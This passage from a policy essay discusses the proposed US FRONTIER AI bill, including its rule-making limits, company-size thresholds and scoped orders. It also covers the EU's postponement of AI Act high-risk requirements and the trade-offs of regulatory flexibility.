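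The usual reply is that elected legislators set the limits and officials act within them. The "narrowly scoped" rule-making authority that Arnold and Llerena propose would fit this arrangement. Its main purpose is to let reporting duties change as knowledge improves. FRONTIER's expiry dates, hearings and court review would give more control than the current practice, in which officials privately ask companies for favours. Publishing a short notice of each provisional order, with technical details removed, would improve control further with almost no downside.

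Frequent rule changes are hardest on small firms, which can't employ people to keep up with them. FRONTIER scales duties to company size to limit this burden. It defines "large" developers as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending need a verifier. Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

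Size thresholds don't help a small firm that builds its product on someone else's model. If an order halted the model behind the hospital's supply agent, the firm that sells the agent could lose its whole business at once. FRONTIER lets the Secretary limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, so the agent could keep ordering gloves while the order blocked the model's hacking abilities. A transition period for low-risk uses would also help, but only if officials know what those uses are.

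### How the EU postponed its own rules

A government can also use flexibility to delay rules, as the EU did with the AI Act. The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, only weeks before that date, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the requirements.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
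|---|---|---|---|
| Most stand-alone uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, while the postponement took about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. A delay is much easier to agree on than a new duty, because no one has to settle what the duty should be.

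The EU had good reason for the postponement, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and enforcing a vague requirement without them would have hurt small firms most. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over frontier developers on August 2 as planned. But the postponement also delays most reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and those reports could have helped officials write better standards.

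FRONTIER's July text has a similar bias. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a company under the law, but could not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models. A more balanced rule would let the agency move a threshold in either direction based on published evidence. It would also keep incident reporting in force whenever officials postponed a more expensive duty.
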